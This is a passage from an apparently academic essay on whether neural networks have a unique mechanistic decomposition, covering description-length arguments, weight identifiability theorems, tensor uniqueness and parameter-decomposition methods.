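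### Which language?

The same hypothesis can have a long description in one code and a short one in another, which Grünwald warns could make L(H) arbitrary. Our code for A, for example, was wasteful because naming two parts in turn also records their order. There are only 45 unordered pairs of 10 parts, so log₂ 45 ≈ 5.49 bits are enough. With this shorter code for A, B saves only 0.17 bits per input, and the crossover rises from about 2,270 inputs to about 17,650.

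Changing the code can also reverse a ranking permanently. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider the features "animal" and "bird". Suppose animals appear in 20% of inputs and birds in 10%. If we report each feature separately, using the best code for its frequency, "animal" and "bird" together take 1.19 bits per input, while "bird" and "other animal" take 0.94. But if we report "bird" only when "animal" is active, the original pair takes 0.92 bits, which makes it the shorter description.

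The usual defence against arbitrariness comes from Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K_U(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program in the language U that prints x. According to the invariance theorem, for any two general-purpose programming languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of running a Python program in LISP by putting a Python interpreter, written in LISP, in front of it. The interpreter has a fixed length, so it adds the same number of bits whatever the program prints.

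The constant can change the order of two candidates only when their complexities are close. At 2,300 inputs, A and B differ by about 40 bits. If the shortest Python programs for two decompositions differ by that much, and c is 500, then switching to LISP could reverse their order by making the shorter program 500 bits longer and the longer one 500 bits shorter. The theorem guarantees the order only when the gap is larger than 2c, which is 1,000 bits here.

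How large c can be depends on which languages we admit. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) warns that it can be arbitrarily large in practice. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) explains how to rig a language by adding a rule that one very short program stands for a long program of our choice. Kolmogorov expected the complexities given by "reasonable" languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), he thought this made the complexity of *War and Peace* unique for practical purposes. A few hundred bits hardly matter for a long novel, but they are more than enough to decide between A and B at 2,300 inputs.

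A monist may answer that c is fixed while the gap between A and B grows by 1.32 bits with every input, so with enough data B would have the shorter description in any language. But the gap grows only because our code is restricted, and Kolmogorov complexity allows every possible program. If both decompositions reproduce the activations exactly, a fixed program can take the complete record of how A accounts for the data, rebuild the activations, and decompose them again with B's parts. Another can do the reverse. The lengths of the shortest programs for the two records therefore differ by at most a constant, however many inputs there are.

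Rissanen and others later replaced the two-part code with a refined version, which assigns one code to a whole family of hypotheses and chooses that code by its worst-case performance. Grünwald explains that this removes the arbitrariness in favourable cases, such as a choice between a few well-behaved families. However, the refined version compares probability distributions and, by design, does not depend on how we parametrise them. It therefore treats two decompositions that give the same outputs on every input as the same hypothesis and cannot choose between them.

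### Which inputs?

The shortest decomposition also depends on the inputs we use. Ayonrinde and colleagues show this for feature splitting, in which a method that is allowed more features replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. Suppose a network has one direction for French text and another for questions, and both are active on a French question. We could keep these two features or split them into "French question", "other French" and "other question", which are never active together. The split version has fewer active features on average, however often French questions occur, so a method that rewards only sparsity will always select it.

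Description length sometimes disagrees. Suppose 10% of the inputs are French and 10% are questions:

| Share of inputs that are French questions | Two features | Three features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.938 bits per input | 0.954 bits per input |
| 5% | 0.938 bits per input | 0.859 bits per input |

Adding French questions to the data can change which decomposition is shortest, even though every weight stays the same. The change happens when French questions make up about 2.5% of the data.

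Braun and colleagues use the training data, which seems less arbitrary than any other choice. But training data are part of a network's history. If two networks trained on different mixtures of text ended up with identical weights, they would perform identical computations, yet this criterion could give them different mechanisms. The computation alone would then not fix the decomposition, contrary to what the monist claims.

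The comparison in the table also depends on coding each feature separately. If we code the features jointly, both versions distinguish the same four cases: neither, French only, question only, and both. They therefore need the same number of bits per input, about 0.848 in the 5% case. Ayonrinde and colleagues require separate coding because people cannot keep track of arbitrary interactions among thousands of features. This is a sensible requirement for an explanation, but it comes from the needs of the reader.

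### The shortest description of what?

Sparse autoencoders are designed to give short descriptions of activations, and parameter decomposition is designed to give short descriptions of the weights that matter on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that researchers want a short description of the computation that turns inputs into outputs, and that neither method gives quite that. They call the description length of the weights used on an input "merely a proxy measure" for the description length of that computation. They have no reason to believe their proxies are the best ones, and they say that nobody has a principled, general measure of how simple a part's computation is.

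Rank can fail as a proxy for simplicity. A rank-one matrix can send a single number to a thousand ReLU neurons, each with its own threshold. Together, these neurons can compute a curve with a thousand bends, even though one is the lowest rank a non-zero matrix can have. The identity matrix for a thousand neurons has rank 1,000, but it only passes its input on unchanged.

We also need to know who will receive the description. Bushnaq and colleagues group pieces into parts with two recipients in mind. One wants to understand the whole dataset and receives the full list of parts once, then only the names of the parts used on each input. The other wants to understand a single input and receives just the parts used on it. The factor α sets the weight given to each recipient. Bushnaq and colleagues justify both ways of measuring length by what makes explanations easier for people to understand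 and combine.

For a single input, someone who receives the full list would prefer A, which takes about 1,007 bits compared with 4,005 for B. But someone who receives only the parts in use would prefer B, because it needs one 100-bit part and A needs two.

### When the smallest description is unique

In one well-known case, the smallest description is unique. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between states, and accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. It is deterministic if its current state and the next symbol always determine its next state. A set of strings is a regular language if some finite automaton accepts exactly those strings. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, every regular language has exactly one smallest deterministic automaton, apart from the names of its states.

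The proof treats two strings as equivalent if adding the same ending to both always gives two strings in the language or two strings outside it. Take the language of strings of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of 1s. The strings 0 and 11 are equivalent because both have an even number of 1s. There are two classes of equivalent strings, those with an even number of 1s and those with an odd number. A deterministic automaton must reach different states on strings from different classes, so it needs at least two states. If it has exactly two, its transitions are fixed, because the class of a string and the next symbol determine the next class.

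Nondeterministic automata don't have this property. They may have several possible moves for the same symbol, and they accept a string if at least one series of moves ends in an accepting state. Here are two for the language that contains a, aa, aaa and so on, where "end" is the only accepting state:

```
Automaton 1:   start –a→ end      end –a→ end
Automaton 2:   start –a→ start    start –a→ end
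```

Both automata recognise the same language with two states and two arrows. One state would not be enough, because the automaton has to reject the empty string and accept a. Automaton 1 moves to the end on the first a and stays there, while Automaton 2 can stay at the start and move to the end on the last a.

The theorem is encouraging for monists because it shows that a strict enough format for descriptions can leave only one shortest description. Networks are deterministic too, but the theorem does not carry over to them directly. In most decompositions of a network, several parts are active at once, much as a nondeterministic automaton can be in several states at once.

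Even where the theorem applies, it identifies the smallest device that recognises a language, which may not be the device we are studying. A machine that counts 1s modulo four and one that counts them modulo six can both recognise strings with an even number of 1s. The smallest equivalent of both is the same two-state automaton, which correctly describes what they have in common but omits that they count modulo different numbers.

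### The network's own language

The monist's best reply to these objections is that a network comes with a natural language for describing it. Its architecture determines which operations are available and how they fit together, so we don't need to consider rigged programming languages. Bushnaq and colleagues defend parameter decomposition this way. Transcoders have wider layers than the original network and often use different nonlinearities, so they can carry out computations that the network could not. Parameter components are new coordinates for the network's own weights, so every combination of them is a possible set of weights for the same architecture.

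For the three-neuron network, the reply rules out the one-ReLU rival, 2 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ − x₂), because it can't be written in the network's own language. The rival formula needs x₁ − x₂ to reach the output directly, but everything in the network passes through a ReLU. The closest the network can get is to build x₁ − x₂ as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and substituting this into the rival formula gives the network's own formula, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

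Suppose the network also has a connection that carries the inputs around the ReLU layer, as the residual stream does in a transformer, but training leaves that connection's weights at zero. The network still computes the distance with two neurons. Its architecture now allows the rival formula, which needs only one, so the shortest description of its behaviour using the operations its architecture allows describes a different network. The monist can again exclude the rival by requiring the parts to add up to the actual weights, but the exclusion then depends on that requirement rather than on brevity.

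The architecture also doesn't determine how to measure the length of each part's description. The most literal measure is the count of numbers needed to write the part down. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues study has weight matrices of 768 by 3,072 numbers, and they allowed their method 3,072 rank-one pieces for each matrix. Each piece takes 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers, so all the pieces for one matrix would take about 11.8 million, compared with 2.4 million for the matrix itself. By this measure, the shortest way to state the weights is to leave them undecomposed. A decomposition becomes worthwhile only if we also value short descriptions of what the network does on individual inputs, and then we have to decide how much to value them.

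Gauderis and colleagues also want short descriptions, but they don't base them on the network's architecture. They regard depth as a matter of implementation, because one can flatten a computation with many layers or spread a shallow one over several. They divide the complexity of an explanation into a structural part, which they call objective, and a subjective part, which is the difficulty of relating the pieces to human concepts. But the structural part depends on a probability distribution that the researcher chooses, and Gauderis and colleagues recommend one that favours the structures people are likely to understand.

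Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* examines a promising neutral procedure for finding natural description languages, based on the idea that unnatural computers should be hard for other computers to emulate. Müller imagined universal computers emulating one another at random and asked whether the process settles into stable probabilities, which would show how natural each computer is. He proved that it does not when all computers are included, although restricting the class might remove some of the dependence on the choice of machine. A fixed architecture is such a restriction and rules out many descriptions, but the monist still needs a reason within the network for the lengths assigned to the rest.

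## What can be proved unique about a network

Under certain conditions, a network's outputs for every possible input determine its weights, apart from a few harmless changes. Theorems of this kind appeal to monists because they don't require anyone to choose a description language or a penalty for errors. They also make matching the outputs a much stronger achievement, since another network with the same architecture can't produce them through a different computation.

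### Working out the weights from the outputs

The three-neuron network, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), is small enough to solve by hand. A ReLU neuron bends the output only where its sum is zero. This network's output bends only along the line x₁ = x₂, so both middle neurons must switch on or off there. Each neuron is inactive on one side of the line, and the output rises on both sides, so the two neurons must be active on opposite sides. The slope on each side then fixes the product of the input and output weights of the neuron active there.

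The outputs don't determine how this product is split between input and output weights. If we double neuron A's input weights and halve its output weight, it contributes ½ · ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂), which is the same as before because ReLU(2z) = 2 · ReLU(z). The six weights change from (1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1) to (2, −2, −1, 1, ½, 1). If a neuron also has a bias, a constant added to its weighted sum, the bias must double too. For example, −2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) becomes −1 · ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2), and both give −2 when the inputs are 1 and 1.

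A reparametrisation changes a network's weights without changing the function it computes. In a ReLU network, we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. We can also reorder the neurons in a layer. A set of weights is identifiable if these changes can produce every other set of weights that computes the same function.

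Sussmann (1992) and Fefferman (1994) proved early results for smooth neurons. The main results for ReLU networks are in Phuong and Lampert (2020), *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023), and *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026), which also reviews the earlier theorems.

| Theorem | Neurons | Where the weights are unique | What can still change |
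|---|---|---|---|
| Sussmann | sigmoidal (S-shaped) | networks with no removable neurons, under further conditions | order and signs |
| Fefferman | tanh (also S-shaped) | deep networks, under conditions on the weights; the outputs also fix the architecture | order and signs |
| Phuong and Lampert | ReLU | an open set, if no layer is wider than the one before | order and positive scale |
| Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick | ReLU | an open set, if every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input | order and positive scale |
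| Grillo and Montúfar | ReLU | an open set, for every architecture whose input and hidden layers have at least two units | order and positive scale |

An open set of weight settings is a region with some volume, so at any point in it, every weight can vary a little and the network stays in the region. The ReLU theorems show that such regions exist, but not that training ends in one. Phuong and Lampert also compare a network only with typical alternatives.

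The simplest failures of uniqueness come from spare neurons. If the three-neuron network had an exact copy of neuron A, only the sum of the two output weights would matter, so weights of 0.5 and 0.5 would give the same function as 0.9 and 0.1. Grillo and Montúfar prove that uniqueness can also fail in networks with no removable neurons. They construct an open set of such networks whose weights can vary without changing the function.

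A small example shows how this can happen. Let the first layer compute a₁ = ReLU(x₁) and a₂ = ReLU(x₂), and let the second compute

p₁ = ReLU(a₁ + k·a₂) and p₂ = ReLU((1 + k)·a₂)

The output is p₁ − p₂. Since a₁ and a₂ are never negative, the second pair of ReLUs has no effect when k is zero or more, and the output is always a₁ − a₂. Each layer needs at least two neurons to compute this output. Networks with different values of k therefore have identical outputs, even though p₁ depends only on x₁ when k is 0 and on both inputs when k is 1.

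Connections that bypass a layer, like the one added to the three-neuron network earlier, cause a similar problem. If the bypass carries c(x₁ − x₂) to the output, then

(1 − c) · ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + (1 + c) · ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + c(x₁ − x₂)

gives the distance between the inputs for every value of c. At c = 0 this is the original network, and at c = −1 it is the one-ReLU rival. The residual stream is a bypass too, so theorems about plain layered networks don't carry over to transformers directly.

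Whether a network's outputs determine its weights also depends on which inputs are compared. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which agreement on a limited region of inputs is enough. A language model's inputs, however, are strings of tokens, which are separate points. When each input is 0 or 1, the three-neuron network gives the same outputs as the earlier difference detector, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). For the inputs 3 and 1, the three-neuron network gives 2 and the difference detector gives −2, so agreement on the first four points is not enough to determine the weights.

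### What stays fixed in an attention head

An attention head gives each pair of tokens a score, which determines how much information passes between them. The score is the dot product of a query vector, computed from one token, and a key vector, computed from the other (up to a constant factor). If W_Q and W_K are the query and key weights, the scores depend only on the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. We can therefore insert any invertible matrix M and its inverse between them:

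W_Q M M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) explains that multiplying an attention head's query weights by an invertible matrix M and its key weights by the transpose of M⁻¹ leaves the attention scores unchanged. For example, if the query is (1, 2) and the key is (3, 1), the score is 3 + 2 = 5. If M has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the query becomes (1, 3) and the key becomes (2, 1), so the score is 2 + 3 = 5. The same method works for the value and output weights, which determine what information the head passes on.

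This freedom is much greater than a ReLU neuron's. If the queries have 64 coordinates, M has 4,096 entries and can mix all the coordinates together. A researcher who interprets the seventh query coordinate is therefore interpreting an arbitrary choice of parametrisation.

The products can be unique. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves this for grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share keys and values. If the weight matrices have full rank and the heads' query-key products all differ, the only remaining freedom is in the choice of invertible matrices like M and the order of the heads. Trained weights will rarely break these conditions exactly. But the theorem is about a single attention layer, so it assumes we know that layer's outputs and not just the whole model's.

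### From matrices to tensors

Even if W_Q W_Kᵀ is unique, it is a matrix, and any matrix of rank two or more splits into rank-one parts in infinitely many ways, as the identity matrix did. Rhodes (2009), in *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, contrasts this with a theorem about three-way tensors that Joseph Kruskal proved in 1977. A three-way tensor is a table of numbers with three indices, like a stack of matrices. It has rank one if its entries are products aᵢbⱼcₖ of the entries of three vectors.

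Suppose a tensor is the sum of R rank-one tensors, which gives us three lists of R vectors. The Kruskal rank of a list is the largest number j such that any j of its vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. If the three Kruskal ranks satisfy

k_a + k_b + k_c ≥ 2R + 2

then no other R rank-one tensors have the same sum, apart from reordering and rescaling.

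Consider a layer whose two neurons compute x₁² and x₂², and whose only output is their sum. Since

x₁² + x₂² = ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)²

we can't tell from the output which two squares the layer computes. Now add a second output equal to x₁². The rotated squares can't produce it, because writing x₁² in terms of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ also requires their product. In Kruskal's formula, R is 2 and the two lists of input directions each have rank 2. The list of output directions has rank 1 when there is one output and rank 2 when there are two. The total therefore rises from 5 to 6, exactly the number required. The third index helps because the same parts must account for several matrices at once.

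Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, apply this idea to networks whose neurons raise their sums to a fixed power r. For a network with d₀ inputs, d₁ middle neurons and d₂ outputs, where d₀ and d₁ are at least 2, the weights are unique if

r ≥ (2d₁ − min(d₂, d₁)) / (min(d₁, d₀) − 1)

If every layer has two units, an activation function that squares its input is enough, but with only one output the condition requires cubes. If a layer widens from 512 units to 2,048 and narrows again, as many transformer layers do, the condition requires eighth powers, although Usevich and colleagues point out that this bound can be improved. For deeper networks, they prove that there are only finitely many alternatives.

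These results hold for all weights outside a set with zero volume. A trained network's weights could still be in that set, because training doesn't draw weights at random. One exception is a layer in which two neurons read from the same direction.

### Layers that multiply

*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) studies layers that can be written exactly as a three-way tensor. Each hidden unit of a bilinear layer multiplies two linear functions of the input, w·x and v·x, and writes the product along an output direction p. The unit is a rank-one tensor built from p, w and v, and the layer is the sum of its units. A monist might therefore seem able to use Kruskal's theorem to show that a layer that works in a language model has unique parts.

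One of their language models has 2,048 hidden units per layer and activations with 512 dimensions. No Kruskal rank can then exceed 512, so the theorem covers at most 767 units. *On generic identifiability of 3-tensors of small rank* (2011) later proved uniqueness for typical tensors with up to (a + 1)(b + 1)/16 parts, where a and b are the two smaller dimensions, which allows about 16,400 parts here. But if the layer's tensor does have a unique decomposition into 2,048 parts, those parts are the 2,048 hidden units, so uniqueness would not help a monist who rejected neurons as parts.

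The layer's outputs don't even determine the whole tensor. Swapping w and v changes the tensor but not the product of the two readings, so Pearce and colleagues keep only the symmetric part, which treats the two readings alike. A unit that computes x₁x₂ then becomes two squares:

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

Both squares have the same output direction, so the list of output directions has Kruskal rank 1 and the theorem can't apply, however wide the layer is. The decomposition into squares isn't unique, since x₁x₂ also equals ⅛(2x₁ + x₂)² − ⅛(2x₁ − x₂)².

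Pearce and colleagues use eigenvectors instead of Kruskal's theorem. They choose an output direction and write the layer's effect on it as

λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

where the directions v₁, v₂ and so on are perpendicular. This form is unique, apart from order and signs, if no two of the λs are equal. In a classifier of handwritten digits, only a small fraction of the λs were large. For the digit 5, the first two positive directions detected the top stroke in different positions, and the next two detected the bottom of the digit. Keeping only a handful of directions per digit barely reduced accuracy.

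These results suggest that the method finds real structure, but the decomposition's uniqueness depends on requiring the directions to be perpendicular. Pearce and colleagues suspect that this requirement makes the directions harder to interpret when many of them matter, and they don't guarantee that each direction represents a single concept. The researcher must also choose the output direction, which Pearce and colleagues take from sparse autoencoders in deeper models, and those autoencoders depend on a dataset.

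According to *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), most deployed language models still use gated layers rather than bilinear ones. Gated layers apply a nonlinearity to one of the two readings, so they have no such tensor. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed this nonlinearity from a model with 1.1 billion weights during further training, with a small loss of performance. However, a unique decomposition of the converted model would not be a decomposition of the original.

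### Recovering sparse features

Sparse autoencoders depend on sparsity to determine the features. Suppose every activation vector combines at most k directions from a list of m. David Donoho and Michael Elad showed that, for a known list, this combination is unique if any 2k directions in the list are linearly independent. The red, green and blue directions in the plane meet this condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2. For example, red plus green is (0.5, 0.87), which is also blue with a coefficient of −1.

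An autoencoder has to learn the list as well. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proves that with enough data, the same condition makes both the list and the combinations unique, up to order and scale. When k is 1, one sample along each direction is enough. In general, k + 1 random samples for every possible set of k directions are enough. If 65 of 25,000 directions are active at a time, as in the GPT-2 autoencoder discussed earlier, this comes to more than 10¹⁹⁶ samples. Fewer samples might be enough, but no text corpus could contain more than a tiny fraction of these sets.

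The theorem also assumes that reconstruction is exact and that the number of features is known. Neither assumption holds for sparse autoencoders, so the theorem can't rule out a longer list of features that splits some of them.

### A measurement that changed with the coordinates

Reparametrisation can also show when a measurement depends on arbitrary coordinates. In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (August 2026), Karasan tested one such measurement on five language models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion weights. Karasan rotated each model's residual stream in five ways and adjusted the neighbouring weights to compensate. On test prompts, every model still produced the same tokens, and its numerical outputs were almost identical.

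Parallel analysis estimates how many directions in the activations vary more than they would by chance. It estimates the chance level by shuffling each coordinate's values separately across tokens. Suppose all the activations lie along one line. If the line is a coordinate axis, shuffling leaves their spread along it unchanged, so the method counts no directions. If we rotate the same points onto a diagonal, shuffling scatters them away from the line, and with enough points the method counts one.

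Karasan used the count to help judge whether a passage contained the evidence needed to answer a question. The five models, five rotations and three sets of questions gave 75 comparisons, each with 100 passages. In the median comparison, rotation changed the count for 79% of passages and the final judgement for 26%. Most counts changed only slightly. The median change was 2, and the median count before rotation was 39.

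Random shuffling does not explain these changes. When Karasan repeated the shuffles without the rotation, 74 of 1,200 counts changed and no judgements did. In another control, without rescaling the coordinates, the rotation left the actual spread along every principal direction unchanged, but 1,141 of 1,200 counts still changed.

Two alternative scores, based only on lengths and dot products, changed by less than one part in ten million and separated the two kinds of passage about as well as the original score. The study covers only small models and one kind of measurement, but it supports a monist's suspicion that some disagreements between analyses come from the coordinates rather than the network.

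### Coordinates that don't depend on the parametrisation

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a way to find coordinates that don't depend on the parametrisation. They start from degeneracy, which means that the weights can move in some directions in weight space without changing the network's behaviour. For example, if two activations in a layer are equal on every input in the data, we can move weight from one to the other without changing any output. They also describe degeneracy from ReLUs that are active on the same inputs, and from linear dependence among the gradients passed back to a layer.

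They measure how many parameters really matter by asking how quickly the volume of nearly equivalent weights shrinks as we tolerate less error. If V(ε) is the volume of weights whose error is below ε, the effective number of parameters is

N_eff(ε) = 2ε · d/dε log V(ε)

The parameter count depends on the tolerance ε. Suppose changing a single weight by w produces an error of c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. At large tolerances the w⁴ term dominates and the formula gives half a parameter, while at very small tolerances it gives one. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues call the choice of ε an open problem and suggest choosing it to suit the question.

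The Interaction Basis is a set of coordinates for each layer. To construct it, we first discard directions in which the activations don't vary and rescale the others to have equal spread. We then rotate the axes to separate the directions by how strongly they affect the output, and discard those with no effect. If we apply an invertible matrix to the activations and its inverse to the next weights, the procedure gives the same axes, apart from reflections. But if several directions affect the output equally, we can rotate those axes freely.

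In a follow-up, *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested a variant that accounts for each direction's effect on the next layer. They compared it with principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. The variant found more features that mattered to the computation in a network for modular addition and an image classifier. In two language models, one of them GPT-2, its features were no easier to interpret than the principal components, and they still interacted densely. The method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, so superposition could explain the failure. Either way, coordinates that don't depend on the parametrisation can still be of little help in interpreting a language model.

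### Is only the invariant real?

A monist might respond that only what survives every reparametrisation is real. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) takes a related approach and describes attention through quantities that reparametrisation leaves unchanged, such as the query-key product. The monist would be right that a single query coordinate, or the scale of a ReLU neuron, is arbitrary and shouldn't be treated as a fact about how the network works.

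But taken literally, the test of counting only what survives every function-preserving reparametrisation discards facts that monists need. In the three-neuron network with a bypass, changing c from 0 to −1 preserves the function, but deleting neuron B then has no effect. B's role doesn't survive this reparametrisation, yet it is the kind of fact that mechanistic faithfulness concerns. The monist could allow only reparametrisations that preserve the mechanism, such as doubling and halving, but would then need to know in advance what the mechanism is.

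The response also leaves too many candidates. Karasan's two alternative scores are both unaffected by rotation, but one uses a sharp cutoff and the other a gradual one, and Karasan describes their settings as design choices.

Decompositions of the weights raise the same problem, because even if the weights are unique, there are many ways to divide them. We can split the three-neuron network's weights into A and B, or into 0.7A + 0.3B and 0.3A + 0.7B. If we double a neuron's input weights and halve its output weight, and make the same change to every piece, both pairs still add up to the network's new weights.

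Where theorems single out parts of a network, those parts are neurons, hidden units or whole attention heads. Braun and colleagues look for parts that can cut across these units. Degeneracy research directly inspired their method, but they seek directions in weight space that are degenerate on only some inputs.

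## The argument from the network's weights

Changing a network's weights along some direction can alter its output on one input and leave it alone on another. In the three-neuron network, neuron B's weights make no difference to the output when x₁ is larger, and neuron A's make none when x₂ is larger. Parameter decomposition looks for directions like these and treats them as the network's parts. The monist's argument for it runs:

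1. A network's weights do its computing, and training writes the network's mechanisms into them.
2. Each mechanism is therefore a vector in weight space, and the mechanisms add up to the network's weights.
3. On any one input, the network uses only a few of its mechanisms, and each mechanism is simple.
4. Only one set of vectors meets these conditions.

Therefore that set is the one faithful decomposition.

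The first three premises come from Braun and colleagues, who don't assert the fourth. They say that if a network consists of a unique set of mechanisms, a method of this kind can recover it only where the mechanisms add up as premise 2 describes.

### Why look for mechanisms in the weights

Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves all the weights a little in the direction that most reduces the error. Braun and colleagues say that because this process "iteratively etches a neural network's mechanisms into its parameter vector", it is natural to look for mechanisms in parameter space. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), which extends their work, gives the same reason.

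The reason supports little more than the word "natural". Gradient descent builds the final weights by adding every update to the starting weights, but the updates are not mechanisms, because each one mixes corrections for many inputs and later updates partly undo earlier ones. The place where something is stored also doesn't determine what its parts look like. For example, a compressed archive can hold ten documents without being the sum of ten strings of bits, one per document.

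Braun and colleagues' better argument is that weight space can represent whole mechanisms that other units would split. The full weight vector does everything the network does and the zero vector does nothing, so they expect vectors in between to do part of what the network does. One vector can include weights from many neurons, several attention heads and more than one layer, and can act on several dimensions of the activations at once. A search through weight space therefore rules out less in advance than a search through neurons, although this doesn't show that mechanisms are weight vectors.

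### Turning the conditions into losses

A loss is a number that training tries to make small, and each condition on the parts needs one. In attribution-based parameter decomposition, the January 2025 method of Braun and colleagues, every part P_c is as long as the network's whole weight vector θ. The first loss makes the parts add up to the weights:

‖θ − Σ_c P_c‖²

The second loss keeps the number of active parts small. For each input x, the method estimates how much each part matters from the slope of the output along that part, meaning how fast the output would change if someone began to remove it. It then keeps the k highest-scoring parts, adds them up to get κ(x), and runs the network with those weights alone. If D measures the difference between two outputs, the loss is

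D( f(x | θ), f(x | κ(x)) )

The third loss makes the parts simple by penalising the total rank of the matrices in the active parts. Rank changes in whole steps, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly. Braun and colleagues instead penalise Σ|λ|^p, where the λs are a matrix's singular values (its strengths along its separate directions) and p is between 0 and 1. When p is close to 0, every non-zero λ counts as roughly 1, so the sum is close to the rank.

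This method was expensive, because every part was as large as the network, and it worked only for a narrow range of settings. In particular, someone had to guess k. In June 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced it with stochastic parameter decomposition, which splits each weight matrix W into subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Each subcomponent reads from the direction V_c and writes to the direction U_c. Every one has rank one, so the method has no simplicity loss, and researchers group subcomponents into larger parts afterwards. Instead of choosing k, they train an auxiliary network to predict a causal importance g_c between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. They multiply the subcomponent by

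m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. If g_c is 1, the subcomponent stays at full strength. If g_c is 0, it can end up anywhere between absent and intact. One loss penalises any change that these multipliers make to the network's output, and another penalises Σ|g_c|^p, so that training declares as few subcomponents important as it can.

Scaling the unimportant parts by random multipliers is a stricter test than removing them all at once. Suppose one part raises an output by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both should count as important. Braun and colleagues had already required that inactive parts be removable in any combination, wholly or partly, but they only estimated whether this held. The stochastic method tries out combinations.

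Random trials can still miss the most damaging combinations. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues reported that after training with random multipliers alone, an optimiser that chose the r_c to do as much harm as possible could make the output worse than random. Their adversarial method, which they call adVersarial Parameter Decomposition, therefore trains against such an optimiser as well, though they stop it from tailoring its choices to single inputs. They also define a remainder for each matrix,

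Δ = W − Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

and give it a causal importance of zero on every input. With the remainder included, the parts add up to the weights exactly, and a further loss keeps the remainder small.

### Scoring the identity matrix

These conditions can be tried on the 2×2 identity matrix, which the axis pieces and the rotated pieces divide equally well as far as the sum is concerned. Braun and colleagues derive their losses from the same cost in bits that decides when to merge two pieces:

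cost(x) = Σ (log₂ C + α · rank), summed over the parts active on x

As before, C is the number of parts on the list, and α is the number of bits added for each unit of rank. If C = 1,024 and α = 5, a rank-one piece takes 15 bits whenever it is active, and the undivided matrix, which has rank two, takes 20.

Which pair lets the network use fewer pieces depends on the input. For the input (3, 0), the axis pieces give (3, 0) and (0, 0), so the network needs only the first. The rotated pieces give (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5), and the network needs both. For the input (2, 2), the network needs both axis pieces but only one rotated piece. An input that lies along neither an axis nor a diagonal needs both pieces of either pair.

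| Inputs | Axis pieces | Rotated pieces | Undivided matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the axes | 15 bits | 30 bits | 20 bits |
| On the diagonals | 30 bits | 15 bits | 20 bits |
| In all directions | 30 bits | 30 bits | 20 bits |
| In all directions, with a ReLU on each output | 15 bits | 26.25 bits | 15 bits |

When inputs come from all directions, no rotation is better than any other, and the best decomposition leaves the matrix undivided, as it did earlier for pieces that always work together. Braun and colleagues argue for the same result, that decomposing a layer that performs a linear map on d dimensions should give one d-dimensional part.

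The stochastic method can't return a two-dimensional part directly, because its pieces all have rank one. When Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix into their five-feature toy network, the matrix's inputs lay along the five directions of a pentagon and their sums. No pair of perpendicular axes can line up with more than one of those five directions. The two pieces they found are therefore both needed on almost every input, which indicates that they belong to one part.

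In the last row of the table, the matrix feeds two ReLU neurons. For the input (3, −1), the ReLU turns −1 into zero, so the vertical axis piece has no effect on the output. If both numbers are negative, neither axis piece has any effect. The axis pieces take 15 bits on average. The rotated pieces take 26.25, because the network needs one of them when both numbers are negative and both on the other three-quarters of inputs. So the network's nonlinearity can single out a rotation, as a monist would hope. But the undivided matrix, which matters on three-quarters of inputs, also averages 15 bits. The axis pieces take fewer bits than the undivided matrix if α is above 5 and more if it is below 5.

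The scores also change with the data, even when the matrix stays the same. Without the ReLUs, the axis split wins only when more than two-thirds of the inputs lie on the axes. At α = 20, one-third is enough. The method gives a definite answer once someone has fixed the data and the penalty on rank, but the penalty is not a fact about the network.

### Lookup tables that add up to the weights

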